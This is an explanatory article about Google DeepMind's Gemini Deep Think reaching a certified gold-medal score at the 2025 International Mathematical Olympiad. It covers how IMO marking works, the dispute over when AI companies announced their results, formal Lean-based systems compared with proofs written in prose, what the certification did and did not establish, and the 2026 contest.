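# Gemini Deep Think's Certified Gold-Medal Score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

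## The Olympiad, its marking and the announcements of July 2025

On 21 July 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Deep Think is a reasoning mode in which Google's Gemini model explores several lines of solution and combines them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model solved problems 1 to 5 perfectly, earning 35 of the 42 available points. It scored nothing on problem 6. The lowest gold-medal score among students in 2025 was also 35.

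OpenAI had announced the same score, on the same five problems, two days earlier. IMO coordinators, the contest's own markers, marked DeepMind's proofs, while three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's. People have argued ever since about how much each kind of check can show and whether OpenAI should have waited. Both arguments depend on how the contest runs and how students get their marks.

### The contest and its 2025 results

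The IMO began in 1959 with seven countries and now draws more than a hundred. Each country sends up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. They take two exams on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours without a calculator. Each problem is worth 7 points. Contestants must write complete proofs, so a correct final answer without an argument does not earn full marks.

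Students at the Olympiad write natural-language proofs, which are arguments in ordinary mathematical prose that a person must read to check. Both companies' models did the same in 2025. The DeepMind systems that scored 28 points on the 2024 problems had instead worked in formal languages such as Lean. A formal proof is written in code, and a computer program checks it step by step.

The IMO sets the medal cut-offs each year so that about half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold. The cut-offs change with the difficulty of the problems. Gold required 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, the highest gold cut-off since 2005 in the table on the IMO's *Results* page.

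The same official table lists 630 contestants from 110 countries in 2025, with 72 gold, 104 silver and 145 bronze medals. Some press reports give different figures. *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (The Express Tribune, 2025, carrying a Reuters report) and *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios) report 67 golds, while *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* (Popular Science) reports 641 teenagers from 112 countries. The source of these figures is unclear, so the official ones are safer to use. The official table does not count perfect scores, but *Humans outshine Google and OpenAI AI at prestigious math olympiad* (NDTV) reports five.

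An unusually large number of contestants scored 35. Evan Chen, a coordinator at both the 2024 and 2025 Olympiads, noted a 45-way tie at that score in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). One twelfth of the 630 contestants is about 52, but the IMO could not award 52 golds without splitting the tie. It chose the more generous cut-off of 35 over 36, which would have left at most 27 golds.

The bunching came from the problems. The IMO plans for problems 3 and 6 to be the hardest of their respective days, but in 2025 only problem 6 was as hard as intended. Chen normally counts himself lucky to solve a problem from either slot within four and a half hours. He got up at five in the morning to try problem 3, had a full solution on paper by six, and concluded that the medal cut-offs would be high. He called problem 6 "brutal". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that only six contestants got full marks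 on it and just 55 others got any points. Gemini scored 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists the same marks for three of the six British students, all of whom took gold.

A contestant could thus win gold in 2025 with no points on problem 6, but only with full marks on the other five. By Chen's reckoning, everyone ranked from 9th to 90th had essentially solved five problems. Officially, only 72 contestants won gold, so the last eighteen or so of those students received silver because of small deductions. Gemini would also have scored at silver level if it had lost one point on any of its five proofs, so its result depends a good deal on how strictly the markers graded.

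### How coordinators agree a score

The IMO calls its marking process coordination. The host organisation supplies a team of coordinators for each problem, and they start by solving it. According to Chen, each coordinator tries the problem alone before the team meets to compare the approaches a student might take.

They then write the marking scheme, which sets how many points each kind of partial or flawed solution earns. The schemes are supposed to stay internal, and Chen is deliberately vague about his. In 2024 he worked on problem 5, in which a snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible. The first draft of the scheme took nearly a whole day. It had items labelled A to K, but only two of them, worth one point each, mattered for almost all scripts, and most solutions scored 0, 1 or 7.

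The job is hard because the team has to write the marking scheme before it sees any student's work. On problem 3 in 2025, Chen's team argued at length about a deduction that he thinks never appeared in any script. It was less well prepared for students whose final constant was too low because of a small, fixable calculation error.

Coordinators and the leaders of each national team read the scripts in advance. Students write in their own languages, and the leaders translate where necessary. In 2025, Chen's table had about a hundred scripts in Bulgarian, Persian, Mongolian and several other languages, though he found the handwriting harder to deal with than the languages.

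Finally, each team's leader meets the coordinators by appointment to agree a score for each student. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, and the coordinators try to apply one standard to every country. Disagreements go to the problem captain, then the chief coordinator and, as a last resort, the Jury, the body of team leaders that also picks the problems. Participants jokingly compare the leaders to defence attorneys and the coordinators to prosecutors, though Chen says the meetings are much friendlier than that. He called the 2025 marking scheme harsh, and several times he had to fetch the problem captain to assure a leader that it was that strict.

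An AI company that wanted a comparable score needed the unpublished marking scheme and, ideally, the people who had just spent days applying it. Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator who is also active in the Lean community, wrote on 28 June in Jiang's chat thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) that developers who wanted an independent assessment of written proofs should have approached the organisers some time earlier. He also warned that companies in a hurry might publish while many of the people best placed to comment were still busy at the contest or travelling home from Australia.

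### From the exams to the announcements

The contest took place on the Sunshine Coast in Queensland. The main events ran as follows.

- **15 and 16 July.** Contestants sat the two exams, on a Tuesday and a Wednesday.
- **16 July.** IMO officials met in person with the AI companies that had agreed to cooperate, and the two sides settled on 28 July as the earliest date for announcements. This comes from Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who was relaying what others had told him.
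- **By 18 July.** Coordinators and leaders had settled the students' scores. The British Mathematical Olympiad published its team's marks and the medal boundaries that Friday.
- **19 July.** Students received their medals at the closing ceremony. In a statement for the day, which a participant copied into Jiang's thread, the IMO said that AI companies had privately tested closed models on the problems, but gave no scores. That evening, Queensland time, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei posted his company's result on X. The forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* opens with his text.
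- **21 July.** DeepMind published its result.
- **28 July.** Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, had scheduled its own announcement for this day. It said the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until then.

### The dispute over timing

Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, gave the company's side in posts that Willison collected. Brown said OpenAI spoke to one member of the IMO board before publishing, and the member asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. According to Brown, OpenAI did so, and nobody asked for a later date. He also explained why OpenAI was not in the cooperating group. About two months earlier, the IMO had emailed to invite the company to a formal version of the contest, in Lean. OpenAI was working on reasoning in natural language and declined, and Brown said nobody ever offered it a natural-language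 option.

Samin gave a different account in the comments under *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. He wrote that, according to a friend, the IMO had asked AI companies to wait a week after the closing ceremony, and the organisers had made this request to OpenAI directly. He also cited a coordinator's remark that the jury and coordinators thought OpenAI's behaviour rude and inappropriate.

That remark matches what Myers had written in Jiang's thread, where he reported an opinion rather than a request. He had talked to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party, after OpenAI had already posted. She was happy for him to pass on the general feeling that announcements so close to the contest were rude. He added that coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony. He said he could not speak for the Board, and he did not think OpenAI was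 among the companies that had agreed to cooperate.

Most of these accounts can be true at once. The IMO may well have asked the cooperating companies to wait until 28 July to announce their results. Harmonic said so, and the Reuters report in The Express Tribune gives the same date. OpenAI was not part of that group and may have heard from only one board member, and only about the ceremony. The arrangements seem to have been loose enough to allow this. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, another marker wrote that no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation.

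Samin's claim that the organisers asked OpenAI directly cannot be reconciled with Brown's denial. The claim is second-hand, but Brown is an interested party and did not name the board member, so neither statement settles the question. Someone involved in the IMO's arrangements told Samin that OpenAI could probably have joined the 16 July meeting if it had contacted the organisers beforehand and offered to cooperate. If that is right, the fairer complaint is that OpenAI never asked what the others had agreed to, not that it broke an agreement of its own.

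The accounts also conflict on whether OpenAI posted before or after the closing ceremony ended. Samin said before. Brown said after, and put the post at about 1 a.m. Pacific time, or 6 p.m. in Queensland. A volunteer grader who was annoyed with the AI companies wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that one of them had posted within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The grader did not name the company, but the timing fits OpenAI. Myers objected that the post came before the closing party, which is compatible with Brown's version. OpenAI most likely posted after the medals were awarded and before the party. None of these people recorded when the ceremony formally ended, so the question is not fully settled, but Samin's version has the least support.

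The exact minute hardly mattered to the grader, who thought the students deserved to have the attention to themselves for much longer than an hour. The press coverage that followed was mostly about AI models. The post also put pressure on OpenAI's competitors. The grader recalled that at the dinner straight after the ceremony, employees of another AI company brought laptops over to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

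Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the company had not announced its result on Friday, 18 July, because it respected the Board's original request. By his account, the Board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. He said DeepMind now had permission to publish. A rumour spread over the weekend that Google's publicity department had caused the delay. Willison, who had mentioned the rumour, corrected himself after reading Hassabis's statement. Thang Luong, who led the project, also told Axios that Google had waited for the IMO's certification out of respect for the students.

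Yet DeepMind announced its result on 21 July, a week before 28 July. Hassabis mentioned no date, and he did not say who gave permission or whether the other companies also received it. Perhaps the IMO let DeepMind announce early because OpenAI's post had left little reason to wait. Or the Board's first request may have set conditions but no date, with 28 July added later, at the meeting Samin described. Hassabis's phrase "all AI labs" suggests that he believed the request covered OpenAI, but Brown said OpenAI never received such a request.

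## Machine-checked proofs in 2024 and written proofs in 2025

DeepMind scored its 28 points in 2024 with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the systems solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved problems 1 and 2, as well as problem 6, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, one of which was the Turbo the snail problem that Evan Chen helped to mark.

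Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both IMO gold medallists, marked the solutions under the contest's scoring rules. Gowers is a Fields Medal winner, and Myers chaired that year's problem selection committee. They gave 7 points for each of the four solved problems and nothing for the others. In Jiang's thread, Ralph Furman argued that the result was morally a gold, since any student who solved those four would have earned a partial mark on another problem. Myers disagreed, replying that coordinators are good at refusing marks for vague resemblances to the marking scheme and that the most obvious ideas on a hard problem may earn nothing.

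### How the 2024 systems worked

People first translated each problem by hand, into Lean for AlphaProof or into AlphaGeometry 2's own small language.

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepMind earlier used for chess, shogi and Go. It tries to prove or disprove a statement written in Lean by searching over possible proof steps. DeepMind trains the language model on each proof that Lean confirms, so the model can then handle harder statements.

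Such a loop needs far more formal problems than people have written. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on millions of statements in the weeks before the contest. Translation errors do little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a statement that the system can prove or disprove. In the contest, however, a proof of a mistranslated problem would earn no points.

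AlphaProof continued training during the contest. It generated variations of each contest problem, learned from the ones it could prove, and repeated this until it found a full solution. Jason Rute (2024), a participant in the Lean forum, relayed examples from a podcast interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might first try the statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. Students also try special cases, but they have four and a half hours for three problems. DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

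*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaGeometry 2's language, which is built from short predicates stating, for example, that two segments have equal length or that four points lie on a circle. A symbolic engine starts from the given facts and applies a fixed set of deduction rules until it can derive nothing new. If it has not reached the goal, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again.

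On problem 4 in 2024, contestants had to prove that two angles in a figure add up to 180 degrees. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point to the figure to form a right angle, which created several pairs of similar triangles. It finished the proof 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem.

Chervonyi and colleagues call the need for manual translation a major weakness. When they asked Gemini to translate instead, it was correct on 33 of the 44 IMO geometry problems that the formal language could express. The language covers 88% of the IMO geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024, but it cannot express inequalities or three-dimensional geometry.

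### What a Lean check leaves to people

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, and nobody has to read the argument to be sure of it. But the check needs some care. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers recommends that a solution use only Lean's three standard axioms, and warns that extra code in a solution file can change what the original statement means. Before the 2025 contest, he noted in Jiang's thread that AI systems can discover bugs in the checking procedure during training. Careful engineering can deal with most of these technical problems.

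Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question that the students answered. Problem 3 of the 2025 contest shows how a mismatch can arise. In that problem, a function $f$ from the positive integers to the positive integers is "bonza" if $f(a)$ divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all positive integers $a$ and $b$. Contestants had to determine the smallest real constant $c$ such that $f(n) \le cn$ for every bonza function $f$ and every positive integer $n$.

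The answer is 4. The proof in the Lean community's *IMO 2025 Q3*, which follows Evan Chen's notes, goes roughly like this:

1. Setting $a = b = n$ shows that $f(n)$ divides $n^n$.
2. Unless $f(n) = n$ for every $n$, one can show that $f(p) = 1$ for every odd prime $p$.
3. Suppose an odd prime $p$ divides $f(n)$. Setting $a = n$ and $b = p$ shows that $f(n)$ divides $p^n - 1$. But $p$ does not divide $p^n - 1$, so this is impossible, and $f(n)$ must be a power of 2.
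4. Setting $a = n$ and $b = 3$ shows that $f(n)$ divides $3^n - 1$. For even $n$, the largest power of 2 dividing $3^n - 1$ is four times the largest power of 2 dividing $n$, so $f(n) \le 4n$. For odd $n$, step 1 forces $f(n) = 1$.

It remains to show that no smaller constant works. Take $f(n) = 1$ for odd $n$, $f(n) = 16$ for multiples of 4, and $f(n) = 4$ for all other even numbers. This function is bonza, and $f(4) = 16 = 4 \times 4$.

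A translator might put the question into Lean by leaving a blank for the answer and asking for a proof that the blank is the smallest constant with the required property. A solver could then fill the blank with an expression meaning "the smallest constant with the required property", which Lean would accept as a real number. The solver would still have to prove that such a constant exists, which takes most of the argument above. But it would not have to state that the constant is 4 or find the function that rules out anything smaller, so an IMO marker would not give it full marks.

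Myers gives an example in which the same trick makes the problem trivial. Suppose the task is to find every exponent $n$ for which $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. The answer is 1 and 2, and proving it requires Fermat's Last Theorem. A solver could instead copy the description of the set into the blank and prove in one line that the set equals itself. Lean would accept this, so Myers wants a person to inspect every answer.

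A translator can close the loophole by writing the answer into the statement. Harmonic, the start-up that waited until 28 July, did this in its published Lean files, where the statement for problem 3 already contains the number 4. Myers calls this "easy mode" because the prover is given the answer. Harmonic's system found the 4 itself, using a language model, but a reader cannot tell that from the Lean proof alone.

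Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean can also cause trouble because it stops at zero, so 3 minus 5 equals 0. If a translator used it in the definition of bonza, the condition would hold automatically whenever $f(b)^{f(a)}$ was at least as large as $b^a$, because every number divides 0. The function $f(n) = n^2$ would then count as bonza, and no constant $c$ would work. Harmonic avoided the problem by requiring $b^a$ and $f(b)^{f(a)}$ to leave the same remainder on division by $f(a)$.

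Someone would probably notice that mistake, because the prover would fail to prove the right answer. An error that makes a problem easier is harder to notice. Myers mentions, for example, benchmarks that require a proof of only one direction of an "if and only if" statement.

Developers also have some freedom in how they translate the problems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in Jiang's thread that he had suggested an official Lean version of the 2025 problems to the organisers but received no reply. Without an official version, he pointed out, each team could choose its own translation, or privately try several until its system made progress.

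### What DeepMind disclosed about the 2025 system

DeepMind had already tested a natural-language system on the 2024 problems, but said only that the results showed great promise. Thang Luong led that work and then the 2025 project. DeepMind thanked Evan Chen, among others, for helping to evaluate the earlier system.

The 2025 model read the official problem texts and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, with no translation in either direction. Luong and Lockhart say it did so within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. They describe four ingredients:

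- Parallel thinking, Deep Think's method of working on several solutions at once.
- Extra reinforcement learning, with new techniques that can draw on more data about multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.
- Access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems.
- General hints and tips in the model's instructions on how to approach IMO problems.

They also thank about fifty experts for providing data and evaluations. The Gemini model therefore had a good deal of additional mathematical preparation, some of it aimed at the IMO. By contrast, OpenAI's Alexander Wei, whom Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the company had not reached its result through "narrow, task-specific methodology".

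DeepMind's announcement leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge how the model got its score:

- **Compute.** Luong and Lockhart do not say how much the model used or how many lines of thought it ran in parallel. The time limit says little about this, since a company can fit an enormous amount of computation into four and a half hours by using more machines.
- **Attempts.** They do not say whether the team ran the model once on each problem or many times, or who chose the version to submit.
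- **Prompts and corpus.** They publish neither the hints nor the solutions. It is also unclear whether the model could look up solutions while it worked or only learned from them in training.
- **Training signal.** Lean can tell a formal system automatically whether a proof is correct. Luong and Lockhart do not explain what took its place for written proofs.
- **Tools.** Wei said OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. Luong and Lockhart make no such statement. They do call their approach purely natural-language, which suggests that the model did not use a formal prover, but it does not settle whether the model could run code or search the web.

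The number of attempts matters most for the comparison with students. Before the contest, Myers and Buzzard both said that a company should not generate a hundred solutions and let its staff pick the best. Myers thought several attempts were acceptable if the AI decided which ones to put forward and kept them to a human length. Deep Think's parallel exploration could meet that standard if the model made the choice, but DeepMind has not said enough to establish whether it did.

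### Formal systems on the 2025 problems

Two other companies solved the same five problems with formal systems in 2025, although one of them needed extra time. DeepMind's switch to prose therefore did not mean that formal methods had reached their limit.

The IMO officially invited ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance Seed (2025), its AI research team, reported that its Seed Prover had spent three days on the problems and earned a certified 30 points, a silver-level score. It got full marks on problems 2 to 5, 2 points on problem 1 and none on problem 6. Seed Prover had found the right construction for problem 1 but had not proved the result by the IMO's 18 July deadline. Lean can only accept or reject a proof, so the 2 points had to come from human markers. Seed Prover later finished the proof after four days of searching, which would have raised its score to 35.

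Seed Prover solves hard problems by first proving many smaller results. *Seed-Prover* (Luoxin Chen, Jinming Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the setting that uses the most compute, which starts by generating about 5,000 conjectures related to the problem. The system tries to prove or disprove each one, keeps what it proves as lemmas, and uses those lemmas to generate more conjectures. After several days it has thousands of lemmas, and it selects a few hundred of the most useful for the main proof. The proofs of problems 3 and 4 each took three days and were about 2,000 and 4,000 lines long, respectively. A separate geometry system solved problem 2 in two seconds.

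Harmonic's system, Aristotle, also solved problems 1 to 5. Achim, Best and colleagues (2025), in *Aristotle*, call the result equivalent to a gold medal. They counted a problem as solved only if the system produced a complete machine-checked proof. Aristotle drafts a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas and translates those into Lean. It then searches for a formal proof of each lemma, and if it can't prove some, it revises the plan and tries again. For the contest, Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, ran many copies in parallel and kept training the model on its own attempts.

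People translated the problem statements for both systems, and language models proposed an answer when a problem required one. Both companies used separate geometry programs, as DeepMind had in 2024, so Lean did not check every solution.

Combinatorics remained the weak spot. Both problems that DeepMind left unsolved in 2024 were in combinatorics, as was the one whose proof ByteDance finished late. *Seed-Prover* reports solving 72 of 85 older IMO problems in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. Part of the difficulty is that facts people see at a glance may be awkward to express in Lean. For example, a natural proof of problem 1 in 2025 uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. Aristotle found a more algebraic proof that avoided the geometry, unlike most of the human proofs Harmonic's team had seen.

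### What changed between the two years

| System | Problem statements | Form of the proofs | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Translated by people | Lean and a geometry language | Minutes to three days | 28 points |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | Official text | Ordinary prose | Within 4.5 hours | 35 points |
| Seed Prover, 2025 | Translated by people | Lean and a geometry language | Up to three days | 30 points, with a fifth full proof after the deadline |
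| Aristotle, 2025 | Translated by people | Lean and a separate geometry solver | Not given in Harmonic's paper | Five full proofs |

Working in prose removed the translation step, so there was no doubt that the model had answered the right question. It also let one model handle geometry, number theory and combinatorics, whereas DeepMind had needed two systems in 2024.

The gain in speed was large, but it may be weaker evidence about the two methods than it seems, because formal systems also improved quickly. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), published that December, reports that a newer version proved the first five problems in Lean within 16.5 hours. DeepMind did not publish how much computing Deep Think used, so nobody outside the company can compare the methods on that measure.

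Because the 2025 proofs were written in prose, a computer could no longer check them. Harmonic gives an example of the kind of mistake a grader could miss. One of Aristotle's informal drafts for problem 4 used "decreasing" for three different things: a sequence that always falls, one that never rises, and one that falls at some point. This left a gap in the argument, which Aristotle repaired when it turned the draft into Lean. A person marking only the prose would have had to spot the gap unaided. *Aristotle* argues that checking a complicated written proof can be almost as hard as finding one.

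Gemini's proofs came with no machine check, so its 35 points depended entirely on how carefully people read them. This was manageable for five Olympiad solutions, because the proofs were short and the coordinators had just spent days marking the same problems. Written proofs are also more useful to students, who could hardly learn from a 4,000-line Lean proof.

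## What the IMO coordinators certified

DeepMind's Luong and Lockhart wrote that the company was in the first group whose results IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified", using the same criteria as for students. They quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the 35 points as a gold medal score and said graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

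Luong and Lockhart write at the end of the same post that the IMO confirmed the submitted answers were complete and correct, but did not review DeepMind's system, processes or underlying model. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Dolinar as saying of AI entries in general that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much compute a company used and whether people were involved, or confirm that the results were reproducible.

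These statements are compatible. A coordinator can tell from a proof whether each step follows and how many points it deserves. But the proof would read the same if the model had written it in an hour on one machine, if the company had picked it from a thousand attempts, or if a staff mathematician had supplied the main idea. The IMO therefore vouched for the five written solutions and their marks, while only DeepMind vouched for the claim that its model had produced them directly from the official problems within four and a half hours.

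A student's medal is assurance of both the score and the exam conditions. Invigilators watch the contestants, who have only pen and paper and may not talk to one another, so coordinators can agree on 7 points without asking whether the student had help. As far as anyone has reported, DeepMind's model had no invigilator, so readers who take "gold-medal standard" to cover the exam conditions as well are relying on the company for that part.

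### How official the marking was

Some graders at the 2025 Olympiad doubted that the grading of AI solutions was official. The volunteer grader who described laptops at the closing dinner wrote in *IMO 2025* that claims of AI solutions being "officially graded" were misrepresentations at best. The grader argued that a company can easily ask a couple of individual coordinators for an opinion, but that this is very different from sending solutions through a channel that the people in charge of the problems and the marking have all endorsed.

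Another coordinator, writing anonymously, also saw company representatives with laptops at the closing party and advised some scepticism about any claim that coordinators had verified a result. Marking of that kind bypasses the confidential marking scheme, the team leaders and the discussions that keep marks consistent.

Neither account names the company with the laptops, so neither is evidence that DeepMind's staff did this. Hassabis said DeepMind held back its announcement on the Friday, which suggests that the company had its solutions ready a day before the party, though he did not say when the markers finished. But the grader who complained about the words "officially graded" probably had DeepMind's claim in mind, among others, because DeepMind used those exact words.

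The IMO's president publicly confirmed DeepMind's score, which is stronger support than the opinion of a coordinator or two. There is also some indirect evidence that the markers applied the real marking scheme to the cooperating companies. ByteDance received 2 points on problem 1, which is hard to explain without a scheme for partial credit. As far as anyone has reported, DeepMind had no team leader to argue for more points, but that would have been a slight disadvantage, if anything.

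If the markers skipped the consistency check, that was the more serious omission. Gemini's score was the minimum for gold, so it would help to know whether the problem captains reviewed its marks alongside the students'. Neither Dolinar's official confirmation nor DeepMind's post gives the number of markers, their names or how they settled the scores.

### The missing rules

Kevin Buzzard criticised the IMO for publishing no rules for AI entries. Without published rules, an outsider cannot tell what a company had to do to earn a certified score, or whether two certified companies worked under the same conditions.

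The Express Tribune reported that 2025 was the first year in which the IMO officially coordinated with AI developers, and that IMO judges certified those companies' results. The other known arrangements, such as the meeting on 16 July, mostly concerned who took part and when they could publish. No written procedure on computing power, tools, attempts or human help appears to be public.

The volunteer grader wanted companies to test their models in a controlled environment, under public conditions set by an outside party. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students that met in Bolivia at the end of July 2025, drafted such conditions within days. According to the committee minutes of the IOI (2025), Benjamin Burton, an Australian member, cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a cautionary tale. He said people had objected mainly to the lack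 of transparency and advance notice, and wanted attention to stay on the students.

The committee's draft divided AI companies into two groups:

- **On site.** Staff could check, for example, that the company's system had no internet access. The company could then say that IOI staff had verified that there was no meaningful human interaction and that it had kept to the contestants' time and submission limits.
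- **Online.** The company took part on its honour. It had to say that nobody had verified or supervised its work with regard to human interaction.

Both groups had to wait a week after the closing ceremony and get the IOI's approval before publishing. The IOI also asked them to describe any human interaction in as much detail as possible. The committee was also improvising. Shortly before the contest, no company had signed an agreement, and only the company on site had a protocol to follow.

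DeepMind's IMO result would have belonged in the IOI's online group, unless IMO staff watched the model run and no one reported it. The note at the end of DeepMind's post is close to the disclaimer the IOI required, but the IOI would also have required the company to address human involvement.

### How much the conditions can change a score

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner who won IMO gold as a boy, explained on Mastodon why such details matter. He argued that some students who might not reliably win even bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold on the same exam under some of the altered rules he imagined. The table compares his changes with what DeepMind reported.

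| Tao's change to the exam | DeepMind's account of its own run |
|---|---|
| Students get several days, or a machine that fits months of thinking into the same few hours | Within 4.5 hours, with no figure for compute |
| The team leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient form | The model read the official text |
| Students may use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | Access to a corpus of good solutions, with no statement about other tools |
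| All six students work on one problem together and share their progress | The model explored and combined several solutions in parallel |
| The leader suggests good approaches and steps in when a student goes astray | General hints in the instructions, with no statement about stepping in |
| The leader submits only the best of the team's solutions | No statement |
| A team with no good solution withdraws, and nobody hears that it took part | An open report that problem 6 went unsolved |

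The coordinators could not rule out any of the first six changes by marking the finished proofs. The IMO did not try to rule out three of them, since it certified ByteDance's score even though its system used translated problems, a proof assistant and three days of computing. An IMO certificate in 2025 therefore did not mean that a system had worked under the students' conditions.

The organisers were better placed to deal with companies that withdrew silently, because they knew which ones had agreed to cooperate. But DeepMind did not name the other companies in its cohort, and one with a poor score could have kept quiet. The anonymous coordinator pointed out that students cannot do this, because the IMO publishes their marks even when they score zero. The announced scores may therefore give too favourable a picture of how AI systems did overall, though this is no reason to doubt Gemini's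 proofs.

Riehl focuses on best-of-n selection, in which a model generates several solutions, grades them itself and submits the strongest. She compares this to students who work separately, then meet and submit only the best solution. Students would probably score higher too if the IMO allowed this, so she considers a head-to-head comparison unfair.

Her comparison works well against the medal claim. It works less well against the claim that the model can do the mathematics if the model itself chooses among the arguments, as Myers wanted, because recognising which of ten plausible arguments has no gap is a large part of proving anything.

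People more impressed by the 2025 results replied that these conditions matter mainly for comparing systems. Almost any group of ordinary school students would score close to zero even with extra days, teammates and the right to submit their best attempt. Using many processors also doesn't make a proof by Gemini any less correct.

The certification is good evidence that the proofs are correct, but it doesn't show how reliable the model is. If a system solves a problem once in a hundred runs and a person has to find the successful one, a mathematician cannot count on it for the next problem. The IMO's review also could not have detected human help. If a person had supplied the decisive idea for problem 3, the proof would still deserve 7 points, but it would show little about Gemini's ability. Nothing in DeepMind's account suggests that this happened.

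Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported competition result unless the company had disclosed its method in advance, adding that he did not have a particular result in mind. Evan Chen congratulated the researchers and was impressed by how far language models had come in a year. But he found medal comparisons between people and computers more distracting than helpful, and told his readers they would be better off trying the problems and reading the solutions.

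The volunteer grader also objected to comparisons between years, because the exam's content varies so much that a like-for-like comparison of AI models across two Olympiads is essentially impossible. This affects how to interpret DeepMind's rise from 28 points to 35, since the first five problems in 2025 were unusually accessible. The model may have improved a great deal, as Chen thought, but the seven-point gain may not be a good measure of how much.

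### The 2026 contest

The IMO seems to have had a more settled procedure by July 2026, when it met in Shanghai. Two Chinese companies soon announced perfect scores of 42. According to AFP, Huawei achieved this with a system called Celia, and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) with dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

Xiaohongshu said that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging. AFP does not report who marked Huawei's solutions, so the two companies' results may not have been checked in the same way.

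The fullest description of the procedure comes from an article on a Chinese news portal, 网易's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026). It ran in this order:

1. The students finished the day's exam.
2. The organisers sent that day's problems to the companies.
3. The model read the English text and wrote its proofs, while staff did nothing except keep the system running.
4. The company submitted its answers as a PDF before a deadline.
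5. IMO markers from several countries graded the answers by the contest's official standards.

AFP also reports the delayed release and the time limit, and quotes Xiaohongshu's statement that the rules "strictly prohibited" any human intervention.

These rules, if the companies followed them, closed several of the gaps from 2025. Having an international group of markers receive submissions by a deadline is much closer to ordinary coordination than making a request at a party. The ban on intervention prevents anyone from steering the model or picking its best answer. Having the model read the English problems directly removes any advantage from a helpful translation.

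The rules evidently allowed other things that students may not do. According to 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), Xiaohongshu's system generated several candidate proofs, checked them for missing conditions and logical jumps, then revised them and merged the results into one answer. It could repeat the checking and revising several times, and it ran Python code to help with the analysis. In Tao's terms, this is like giving the students a computer and letting them pool their solutions, though without a team leader to choose among them.

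Dolinar's caveat about reproducing results also still applied. Xiaohongshu released a model called dots3-note Preview on 14 August, but van Weelie (2026) points out in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that the certified score of 42 points belongs to a branch of that model running inside a purpose-built system. People who download the public version do not get that system.

It is also unclear how anyone enforced the ban on human help. None of these reports mentions an IMO observer at the companies, and the source for the ban is Xiaohongshu. A company that ran its model on its own machines would have been in much the same position as the IOI's online entrants a year earlier. The procedure also kept AI out of the news only briefly. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the contest ended on Monday 20 July. The article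 appeared two days later, when Xiaohongshu's result was already public, so any waiting period was much shorter than the week that many coordinators had wanted in 2025.

By then a perfect score was no longer rare among AI systems. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the 2026 questions to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. All four scored 42, though the IMO was not involved in the test.

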